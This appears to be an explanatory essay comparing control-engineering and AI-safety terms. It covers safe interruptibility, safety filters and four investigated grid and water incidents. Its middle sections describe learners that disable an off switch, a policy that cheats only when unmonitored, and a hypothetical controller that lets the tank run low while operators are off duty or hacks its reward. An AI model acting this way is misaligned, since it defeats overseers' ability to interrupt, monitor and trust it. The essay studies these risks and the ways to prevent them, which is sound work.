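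A smooth handover can still leave the wrong setpoint. The engineer Brian Hrankowsky reports in Automation.com's *what is the definition of pid bumpless transfer* that nearly everyone uses "bumpless transfer" to mean, among other things, that the setpoint moves to the measured value when automatic mode returns. In the example, the valve would not jump, but the loop would hold the tank at 2.8 metres until somebody restored the setpoint to 3.

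### How a controller cancels an operator's change

A controller can also counteract an operator's action when it has no fault. Suppose the town draws 100 cubic metres an hour, of which a gravity main supplies 60 and a pump run by the original PI controller supplies 40. An operator wants to lower the tank from 3 metres to 2.5 to inspect a wall, and partly closes the main by hand to cut its flow by 40. If the pump's flow stayed the same, the level would reach 2.5 metres in 75 minutes.

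But the pump speeds up as the level falls. With the gains used earlier, the level drops to about 2.7 metres after two hours and then rises again. After eight hours it is above 2.9 metres, and the pump is supplying nearly all of the missing 40 cubic metres an hour. The controller has almost completely cancelled the operator's change, although it measures only the level and would have done the same if the main had silted up. An MPC scheduler that estimates unexplained losses and corrects for them would also cancel the change.

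The loop that restores a grid's frequency can have the same effect. Suppose power stations A and B both feed an overloaded line, and an operator cuts A's output by 50 megawatts to relieve it. The frequency dips, and the loop raises the output of other stations by 50 megawatts. Because 20 of those megawatts come from B, the load on the line falls by only 30 megawatts.

Investigated accidents with this cause are hard to find in grids and water systems, but aviation has a well-known one. In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when a pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the nose down with the elevators to continue the approach, while the autopilot raised it with the horizontal stabiliser, a separate surface on the tail. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

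The tank's controller meets none of the conditions for resisting shutdown, yet the operator's change fails. In control terms, the change is a disturbance, which the loop is designed to counteract. "Incorrigible" might describe what the operator experiences, but it would lead an engineer to look for an incentive that doesn't exist. Lowering the setpoint to 2.5 metres or switching the pump to manual instead would work immediately, because nothing in the loop acts to preserve its setpoint or mode.

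### What a learner takes from an override

Learning adds a problem that manual mode doesn't solve. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people have to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay inside, even though its reward was set correctly and nobody meant the shutdowns to teach it anything.

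A learner is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it still learns what would be best if no one ever interrupted it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as designing agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

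Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taking the highest value over all next actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action that actually happened

Suppose that each evening a pump controller either keeps the tank full, which earns 8 points, or lets it run low. A low tank earns 10 points if the pump then waits for cheap electricity at night. On half of the evenings with a low tank, an operator intervenes and pumps immediately at the high price, which earns 4 points. Later rewards are not discounted.

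| Method and record | Estimated value of a low tank | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, with the action carried out | 10 | Lets the tank run low |
| Sarsa, with the action carried out | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | Keeps the tank full |
| Q-learning, with the action requested | 7 | Keeps the tank full |

When the action carried out is recorded, Q-learning learns separately that waiting earns 10 and pumping earns 4, and uses the higher figure, while Sarsa averages the two. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also repair Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the operator's.

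The last row of the table shows that the plant's records matter as much as the algorithm. If the log records "wait" even on evenings when the operator pumped, waiting appears to earn 7 on average. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) makes the general point that an algorithm that ignores interventions when it receives the executed action will adapt to them when it receives only the requested one.

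Langlois and Everitt also tested learners in a small grid world where a supervisor could interrupt them unless they first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa like the repaired one did not disable the switch. Ordinary Sarsa did, as did an evolution strategy, which selects whole policies by their total reward. In another test, a supervisor simulated each policy and blocked it from the real task if it cheated in the simulation. The evolution strategy produced a policy that cheated only in the real task.

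These programs had nothing like general intelligence, so avoiding oversight requires less intelligence than Soares and colleagues suggested. They could disable the switch because their designers had given them an action that did so. A pump controller has no such action, but it may have indirect ways to avoid oversight. If operators watch the level closely only by day, a learning controller with a clock among its inputs could come to let the tank run low at night. This is a prediction, not something a utility has reported, but an engineer thinking only about manual override might miss it.

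The proofs apply only to learners that keep a table of values and try every action in every situation endlessly. A neural network trained on a year of plant records does neither. The proofs also require that interruptions leave some chance for the learner's own action to go ahead.

Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable either. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct, but an override is often the first sign that it isn't. If the operator turns on the pumps because a low tank leaves too little water to fight fires, a learner that ignores overrides will run the tank low every evening, and the operator will have to keep stepping in. As before, the fix is to add the fire reserve to the limits.

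Equipment can override a controller too. Motor protection may stop a pump that has started too often, and a utility would want its controller to learn to avoid triggering it. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the algorithms that left the off switch alone also failed to avoid a hazard that made their later actions unreliable. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get both behaviours by treating the two kinds of intervention differently. A utility could record an operator's override as the action taken, and a motor trip as the plant's response to the action the controller requested.

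Planned shutdowns are another exception, and Orseau and Armstrong leave them as an open problem. If the pump will be off for an hour of maintenance while the town draws 100 cubic metres, the tank's water level will fall by a metre, so it has to start at 3.5 metres to stay above 2.5. A learner that acts as if there will be no further interruptions won't raise the level beforehand, but an MPC scheduler will once someone enters the outage in its limits.

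### Policies that depend on a safety filter

A safety filter can override a learned controller far more often than any operator would. Recent research has found that a policy trained behind such a filter comes to depend on being corrected, a problem that is almost the opposite of resisting correction.

In the earlier example, the filter allows at most 120 cubic metres an hour when the tank is at 3.6 metres. Requests for 130, 160 and 200 all become 120 and earn the same reward, so training gives the policy no reason to prefer the smallest. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If someone removed the filter from a policy that requests 200 while the town draws 100, the tank would pass 4 metres in 24 minutes.

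*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) measured this effect in simulated robots that had to avoid one another and fixed obstacles. A standard learner trained with a filter collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. It had overvalued unsafe requests whose consequences the filter had prevented, and its training data contained few near-collisions.

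To fix this, they trained only on the actions that the robots carried out, and added artificial near-collisions labelled with the filter's output. Without a filter, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes when each robot sensed only its surroundings. Policies that received the whole scene had collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes.

*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) calls the same risk in power systems "projection dependence" and proposes reducing the corrections gradually during training. A simpler measure, which Markgraf and colleagues report is common, is to penalise the controller in proportion to each correction. At 0.01 points per cubic metre an hour, the controller would lose 0.8 points for a request of 200 that was corrected to 120, and nothing for a request of 120.

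Other researchers accept this dependence and keep the filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training behind a filter does not reduce performance in the long run if the same filter stays in place afterwards. The proof assumes a filter that blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies trained this way learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. These policies also avoid interruption, but the designers want them to, because the filter intervenes only to prevent harm.

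The two approaches differ in which action the learner trains on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training on the executed action, because otherwise the learner credits outcomes to actions that never took place. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so their learner can train on its own requests. That is reasonable only while the filter remains in place, so a utility that follows their approach should ensure that bypassing the filter for maintenance also switches off the learned controller.

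The number of overrides is useful information. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* trained a grid controller without information about the shield that checks its actions, and treats frequent vetoes as a sign of "poor policy alignment". The shield helped the grid survive under a simple learned policy when a power line failed, but it vetoed the policy's actions frequently. But fewer vetoes would not prove that a policy had become safer, since it might instead have learned to avoid whatever triggers the shield.

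### Which parts of corrigibility apply to a plant

The requirement not to deceive or manipulate people does not apply to a pump controller, which has no information about what people believe and takes no action aimed at changing it. A controller also does not need a disposition to report a broken off switch, because technicians test trips on a schedule. In addition, a separate circuit called a watchdog timer raises an alarm or stops the equipment if the program stops sending it a regular signal.

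The requirement that successors stay correctable does apply to a utility that retrains its controller every night, since each new policy is a successor to the last. A hard-wired trip can stop the pump under any policy because it cuts the pump's power. But it doesn't prevent the overrides in the training data from changing what the next policy does. Safe interruptibility adds something to manual override because it addresses that effect on training.

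Deleting the overridden hours from the data is unsafe, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. If operators step in mostly on hot evenings when demand is high, the remaining data will make a low tank look safer than it is. A utility could instead train two policies in a simulator, one with simulated operator overrides and one without, and compare them. If the policy trained with overrides lets the tank run low only when the simulated operators are off duty, the utility should correct the training before using the policy at the plant.

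## What documented grid and water incidents show

Official investigations have documented real controller failures, beyond the possible ones shown by simulations and hypothetical tanks. In four cases, an official body investigated and automatic control was part of the cause: the Iberian blackout of 2025, the sudden disconnection of data centres from the eastern US grid in 2024 and 2026, a fatal release of water from Cleveland Dam near Vancouver in 2020, and the collapse of the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri in 2005.

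The investigations differ in strength. A panel with a legal mandate studied the blackout, and the US energy regulator appointed independent engineers to study Taum Sauk. Most of the technical account of the Cleveland Dam incident comes from the dam's owner. In August 2026, grid operators presented preliminary findings on the latest data-centre event.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by members from two operators the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports the panel's conclusion that a combination of many factors caused the collapse, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. The blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first in which excessive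 voltage drove the collapse.

To keep voltage down, equipment on the grid has to absorb reactive power. EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, notes that most Spanish renewable plants held a fixed ratio of real to reactive power. At the ratio in the earlier inverter example, a solar farm delivering 500 megawatts absorbs 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 200 megawatts, it absorbs only 40 megavars, and if it disconnects, it absorbs none. Either change raises the local voltage. A connected plant that controlled voltage would respond to that rise by absorbing more.

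ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reports that plants delivering 355 megawatts disconnected around Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. Spain lost 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds, and the disconnected plants stopped absorbing reactive power. Each loss pushed the voltage higher, and more plants reached the level at which their protection disconnects them. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports a complete blackout at 12:33:29, which was 32 seconds after the first of these losses.

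Several other weaknesses left little time to intervene. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, so plants had little margin before they disconnected. Many of the plants' protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid. Operators switched shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some earlier because voltage was low during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, with no time to connect the rest.

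One automatic defence, load shedding, disconnects customers when frequency falls. It operated in both countries, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage.

The renewable plants' controllers did what the rules required. According to EPRI, Spain had for many years required plants to be able to control voltage, but the system operator had not used that capability. In a statement published by Strategic Energy, industry associations say that renewable plants were not legally allowed to take part in voltage control at the time. The two accounts are compatible, since a plant can be required to have equipment that it is not allowed to use. Spain changed the relevant rule, Operational Procedure 7.4, in June 2025.

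A control engineer would say that voltage was outside the loop, because the plants' reactive power did not depend on it. That description implies that any fast cut in output will raise the voltage, which ENTSO-E also found. It also leads directly to the repair that ENTSO-E recommends, according to pv magazine, which is to replace fixed-ratio schemes with active voltage control. The term "specification gaming" does not identify the cause. The inverters did satisfy a specification without producing the outcome people wanted, but they searched for nothing and had only one possible response. The plants' specification was "misaligned" in the broad sense, but calling it that would not have helped anyone work out which measurement to add.

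### Whether power companies gamed a rule

Conventional generators had a different rule, which required their reactive power to match a reference value at least 75% of the time. The rule did not specify how they should respond to fast changes, and a generator that missed the target faced no economic consequence. ENTSO-E found that some generators missed the target, though it said some may have had exemptions.

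If the 75% applied to each day, a company could have its generator follow the reference for 18 easy hours, ignore it for the six hours when the grid most needed help, and still comply with this rule. That would be specification gaming by the company, and its controllers would only be carrying out its choice. Unlike the fixed-ratio inverters, the company would also pass the adaptation test of agency, because it would probably change its behaviour if missing the target began to cost money.

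But the generators that missed the 75% target in ENTSO-E's finding broke the literal rule, whereas gaming means satisfying it. ENTSO-E gives no motive in its briefing, and a company that pays nothing for missing a target has no need to look for a loophole. "Unenforced rule" is a simpler and better description, and it changes the remedy. A regulator can enforce a rule by attaching a payment or a fine to it. To prevent gaming, the regulator would also have to rewrite the rule so that a good average could not compensate for poor performance in the critical hours.

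### Data centres leaving the US grid

Protection systems disconnected power plants in Spain, and similar protective logic has disconnected large customers in the United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, covers the first large case in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

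On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent fault. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so utilities commonly set equipment to reconnect a line automatically. This line's controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end. The first attempts from the two ends were simultaneous, and the other four came one at a time. Together with the original fault, these attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and voltage on the faulted phase fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

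Data centres in the area have batteries or flywheels that take over when voltage dips. Battery systems usually return the site to the grid within moments. But some owners had added a counter that, in a typical setting, moves the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. In a presentation, NERC (2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy.

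The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid. The total reached about 1,500 megawatts, and utility equipment did not disconnect any of it. The grid was never in serious danger, though frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 hertz, and voltage reached 7% above nominal before operators removed capacitors to lower it.

Both sets of controls worked as their owners intended. The line's controls acted to restore a circuit, and the data centres' controls protected computers from an unstable supply. The problem arose from the combination of their timings. If the second round of reconnection attempts had begun more than a minute after the first dip, only two dips would have fallen within that minute. NERC therefore advises grid operators to consider sensitive customers when they configure automatic reconnection.

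A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and neighbouring areas, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 in the morning. The protection system cleared the fault correctly, but data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This drop in demand raised the voltage, and a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts then left the grid as well. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Operators brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes.

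The second group shows the same kind of feedback as in Spain, where each disconnection also raised the voltage and caused others. In Virginia the process stopped after two rounds. The number of rounds depends on how many sites have similar settings and how close the voltage is to those settings, so no single data centre can work out the risk from its own records.

The data centre case suits the word "misalignment" better than the blackout does, because it is the kind of conflict between subsystems that Chin and colleagues count as misalignment. "Specification gaming" still does not fit. The data centres' protection harmed a grid that someone else operates, but it kept the computers running, as the people who specified it intended.

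Engineers also describe the problem as one of "ride-through", equipment's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, and "protection coordination", choosing the settings of separate devices so that they work together. PJM had dealt with the same problem in wind and solar inverters, and in 2019 it and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them. In January 2025, NERC warned that the risk could quickly increase as data centres grew. The event of July 2026 was about two and a half times the size of the one in 2024. The term "misalignment" identifies the conflict, but engineers also predicted that it would get worse and explained why.

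Enforceable rules have lagged behind the diagnosis. Data centres are not subject to NERC's reliability standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for them. The first set is due by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect ride-through requirements until 2027.

### The gate at Cleveland Dam

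A single controller caused the harm at Cleveland Dam. The dam stores drinking water for greater Vancouver and belongs to Metro Vancouver, a federation of local governments. At the time, water left the reservoir mainly over a drum gate, a hollow steel structure 21 metres wide that floats on water in a chamber beneath it. Draining the chamber lowers the gate and releases water into the Capilano River, a popular fishing spot.

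*Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, a case study that the owner's staff reviewed, explains that the dam's gate normally moved automatically to hold either the reservoir level or the river's flow steady. On 1 October 2020, the gate lowered unexpectedly while staff were working on the sensors that control it. The river's flow rose from 1,800 to 11,500 cubic feet per second (about 50 to 325 cubic metres per second), and its level rose by more than 2 metres at a gauge just below the dam. The water swept at least five people downstream, and two of them, a father and son, died.

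A week later, Metro Vancouver (2020) said that the clearest contributing factor was human error in programming the gate's control system. The B.C. Dam Safety Program (2021), the provincial regulator, repeats the owner's finding that maintenance staff had programmed the instruments incorrectly, which created the conditions for the release. Neither account identifies the faulty instruction.

The diagnosis depends on that missing detail. If the maintenance work made the program read the reservoir as too full, lowering the gate was the right response to a false reading, and the repair would be to stop the program from acting on sensors under maintenance. If somebody instead entered a wrong setpoint or gate position, the program carried out a bad instruction, and a limit on how far or how fast the gate could move might have prevented the deaths. "Programming error" covers both possibilities. Control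 engineering has terms that would separate them, but the published findings are too general to show which one applies.

The AI terms are no more useful here. Nothing suggests that the gate's program scored its actions or searched for a way around a rule. Corrigibility is more relevant, because people had to overrule the controller. Daily Hive (2020) reported that staff raised the gate by hand to stop the flow, so the controller did not prevent the correction. The correction came too late for the people in the river, where one witness said the water rose by about 3 metres within three minutes.

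Repairs before 2020 concentrated on the control system. After the mechanical controls let the gate drop unexpectedly in 2001, the owner replaced them with electronic ones, but another unplanned release followed in June 2002 as the new system entered service. The owner then added duplicate measurements and internal alarms. It considered a public warning system but rejected it because of technical difficulties, so the people on the river had no warning in 2020. In 2021, Metro Vancouver turned to ordinary safety engineering, adding an emergency override to the gate and installing sirens and warning signs along the river.

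Metro Vancouver dismissed three employees. According to its *Cleveland Dam Updates* (2023), the province's workplace safety agency accepted Metro Vancouver's own investigation report without further orders, and police and prosecutors brought no charges. CTV News reported that Metro Vancouver had fallen behind on recommendations from earlier safety reviews. There is too little public evidence to tell whether the dismissals were fair, but Dobbe and other critics worry about outcomes like this because they direct attention to the staff closest to the accident.

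### The Taum Sauk reservoir

Taum Sauk has a much fuller public record. The plant stored energy by pumping water to a reservoir on a levelled mountaintop and letting it run back down through turbines. The upper reservoir had no spillway, so only the control system prevented the pumps from overfilling it. Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled it. Water ran over the wall and eroded the rock embankment beneath, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a park superintendent's home and, according to the Southeast Missourian, injured a family.

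For FERC, Hendron, Ehasz and Paul investigated the technical causes of the breach in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006). The controller's program stopped one pump when the water reached a set level and the other at a slightly higher level. It calculated the level from pressure sensors near the bottom of the reservoir. Pressure increases with depth, so the program could convert pressure into depth as long as the sensors stayed in place.

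In 2004, the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir with a plastic membrane to reduce leaks. To avoid making holes in the liner, the installers did not anchor the sensors' protective pipes to the concrete behind it. The current from the pumps bent the pipes, which pulled the sensors upwards. A raised sensor has less water above it, so the program calculated a level below the true one.

On the evening before the collapse, both pumps were running and should have raised the water by about 10 feet an hour, but the recorded level did not change for twelve minutes. Hendron and colleagues conclude that the sensors were probably rising as fast as the water, which added about 2 feet to the error.

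| Quantity | Elevation in feet |
|---|---|
| Reading at which the first pump should stop | 1,592 |
| Reading when an operator stopped the last pump | 1,593.7 |
| Reading at which the last pump should stop | 1,594 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Lower backup probe | About 1,597.4 |
| Upper backup probe | About 1,597.7 |
| Likely peak of the water | 1,597.4 to 1,597.7 |

The first pump stopped automatically. An operator at a remote control centre stopped the other by hand, following instructions to do so just before the reading reached the automatic limit. By then the true level was about 4 feet above the reading. The manual stop worked but did not prevent the overflow, because the operator relied on the same false reading as the program. Waiting for the automatic stop would have made the overflow slightly worse.

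A second system, independent of the pressure sensors, should have stopped the pumps. It used two probes near the top of the wall to detect water. When staff installed the probes in November 2004, either one could stop the pumps, and both sat about a foot or less below the wall's lowest point. A month later, staff changed the program so that the pumps would stop only after both probes had stayed wet for 60 seconds. After the collapse, investigators found the probes higher than where they had been installed. The upper one was above the tops of 33 of the wall's panels, because the embankment had settled unevenly over the years.

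One pump raised the full reservoir by a foot every 15 minutes. After water began to spill over the lowest panel, it would have needed at least another 10 minutes to reach the upper probe and start the 60-second delay. The two systems had separate sensors, as safety engineers recommend, but the second could act only after the overflow it was meant to prevent had begun.

The staff had seen warnings. In September 2005, waves from the remnants of Hurricane Rita washed over the wall. Two days later, employees found the water within 4 inches of the top, although the display showed a safe level. They took one sensor out of the average and added 0.4 feet to the reading. In October, they saw that the pipes had moved and lowered the shutdown levels by 2 feet. The last pump would then stop at a reading 3 feet below the lowest part of the wall, but the error in the reading grew to about 4 feet. On the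 morning before the collapse, a pressure gauge in the power station indicated a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did.

An engineer who blamed the controller's objective or limits would have changed the shutdown levels, as the staff did. That change reduced the risk for a while but left the sensors free to move. An engineer who diagnosed a sensor fault would have identified the cause, expected that the error could keep growing, and anchored the pipes instead. Calling the controller "misaligned" would have misidentified the cause, since the program did stop pumps at the levels people had chosen, as far as its readings allowed.

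Hendron and colleagues list other primary causes, including the narrow margin below the top of the wall, the lack of regular visual checks and the missing spillway. They conclude that a spillway able to carry the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) adds that requiring both probes to be wet removed a layer of redundancy. Leveson's account, which treats accidents as a whole organisation's failure to enforce a safety constraint, covers all these causes.

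The terms "goal" and "misalignment" might describe the people at Taum Sauk better than the control program. According to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007), employees told police investigators that staff had raised the probes so high that water never touched them. The Southeast Missourian reported that they did this to keep the plant running at full capacity. This resembles the incentive to disable an off switch that Soares and colleagues describe, but in an organisation. The evidence on motive is mixed, though. Hendron and colleagues found no document explaining when or why the probes moved, and an internal email gives a more ordinary reason, to avoid "nuisance trips" from waves. Safety engineers know that people often bypass protection systems that stop a plant too frequently.

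### Comparing the vocabularies

The table compares the four cases. The last column gives the terms that best answer the three questions, about cause, prediction and repair.

| Case | What the controller had to do | What it did | Main fault | Most useful terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian renewable plants | Hold a fixed ratio of real to reactive power | Held the ratio while voltage rose | Reactive power did not depend on voltage | Missing feedback |
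| US data centres | Protect the site from disturbances, in many cases by counting voltage dips | Left the grid together | Settings that did not suit the grid | Ride-through, protection coordination |
| Cleveland Dam | Hold the reservoir level or river flow steady | Lowered the gate during sensor work | Programming error, details unpublished | Control or safety terms, once the details are known |
| Taum Sauk | Stop the pumps at set readings | Let the water pass the top of the wall | Loose sensors and badly placed backup probes | Sensor fault, missing constraint |

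"Specification gaming" does not identify the cause in any of the four cases. "Misalignment" fits the data centres and, more loosely, the Iberian plants, where it can describe the gap between a local instruction and the needs of the grid. However, the term adds no prediction or repair that engineers lacked. A lack of corrigibility does not explain what happened at either dam, because people could operate the equipment by hand but had too little time or a false reading.

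The engineering terms do better in this comparison partly because of which cases were selected. Engineers led most of the technical work, so they looked for the faults they knew how to find. The controllers were also simple, using a fixed ratio, a set of thresholds or a counter. A term about exploiting a reward could hardly explain these, so the cases are weak evidence about how well it fits controllers that optimise.

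### The public record on learned and predictive controllers

None of the published accounts of these four cases attributes the failure to reinforcement learning (RL) or model predictive control (MPC). The Iberian plants, the Taum Sauk pumps and the data centres' counters followed fixed rules. The accounts of Cleveland Dam describe an automated gate that people programmed, and do not mention learning or predictive optimisation.

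Four cases cannot show that learned and predictive controllers in utilities have never caused a serious incident. Even a thorough search that found no such incident would be weak evidence of safety while there are so few of these controllers. If a type of controller fails at random at an average rate of λ times a year, the chance of seeing no failures in N controller-years is

P(no failures) = e^(−λN)

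The chance of seeing no failures in N years falls to 5% when the failure rate is about 3/N per year. N years without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about 3/N.

The number of French NAZA controllers, which use model predictive control, grew from 3 to 15 over two years. If the growth was steady, they accumulated about 18 controller-years. Even with a perfect record over that time, the rate of serious failures could still be as high as one per controller every six years. If four water plants had each run a controller trained by reinforcement learning for three years without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one per controller every four years.

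These figures assume that every failure becomes public. If only one in five did, the NAZA limit would rise to almost one failure per controller per year. Showing that such failures happen less than once in 100 controller-years would take 300 controller-years of fully reported operation without a failure. The 65 NAZA controllers planned for the end of 2028 would need more than four and a half years to reach that total. A record without failures would be stronger evidence of a low failure rate for MPC in Dutch waterworks, where predictive controllers have been common for years.

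Reporting is patchy even after major accidents. According to pv magazine, some companies told the Iberian investigators that they had no fault records for disconnections before the blackout, and the investigators could not establish what caused some of those disconnections. WorkSafeBC, British Columbia's workplace safety agency, says it may shorten the findings it publishes, and people who want a full investigation report have to request it in writing. The emails about Taum Sauk's faulty readings in September and October 2005 appear in the public investigation because the reservoir collapsed in December. If the staff had anchored the sensors in November, the public might never have learned of the problem.

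Official investigations also usually follow visible damage, and reward hacking may cause none for a long time. A pump controller that holds its tank at 2.01 metres produces low bills and no alarms. Nobody would investigate until a large fire emptied the tank, and investigators might then blame the size of the tank or the fire service's planning. The selection rule for these four cases is therefore more likely to find a failed sensor than a controller that scores well while failing to provide something people need.

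Researchers can find such behaviour more easily because they record more than a utility normally does. Luo and colleagues, for example, could test their cooling controller's predictions directly. To investigate a learned controller's fault at a waterworks, an engineer would need the version of the policy in use that day, the actions it requested, the actions the equipment carried out, and the reward it recorded. The engineer would also need an independent measurement of the water level, because at Taum Sauk both the program and the operator relied on the same incorrect reading.
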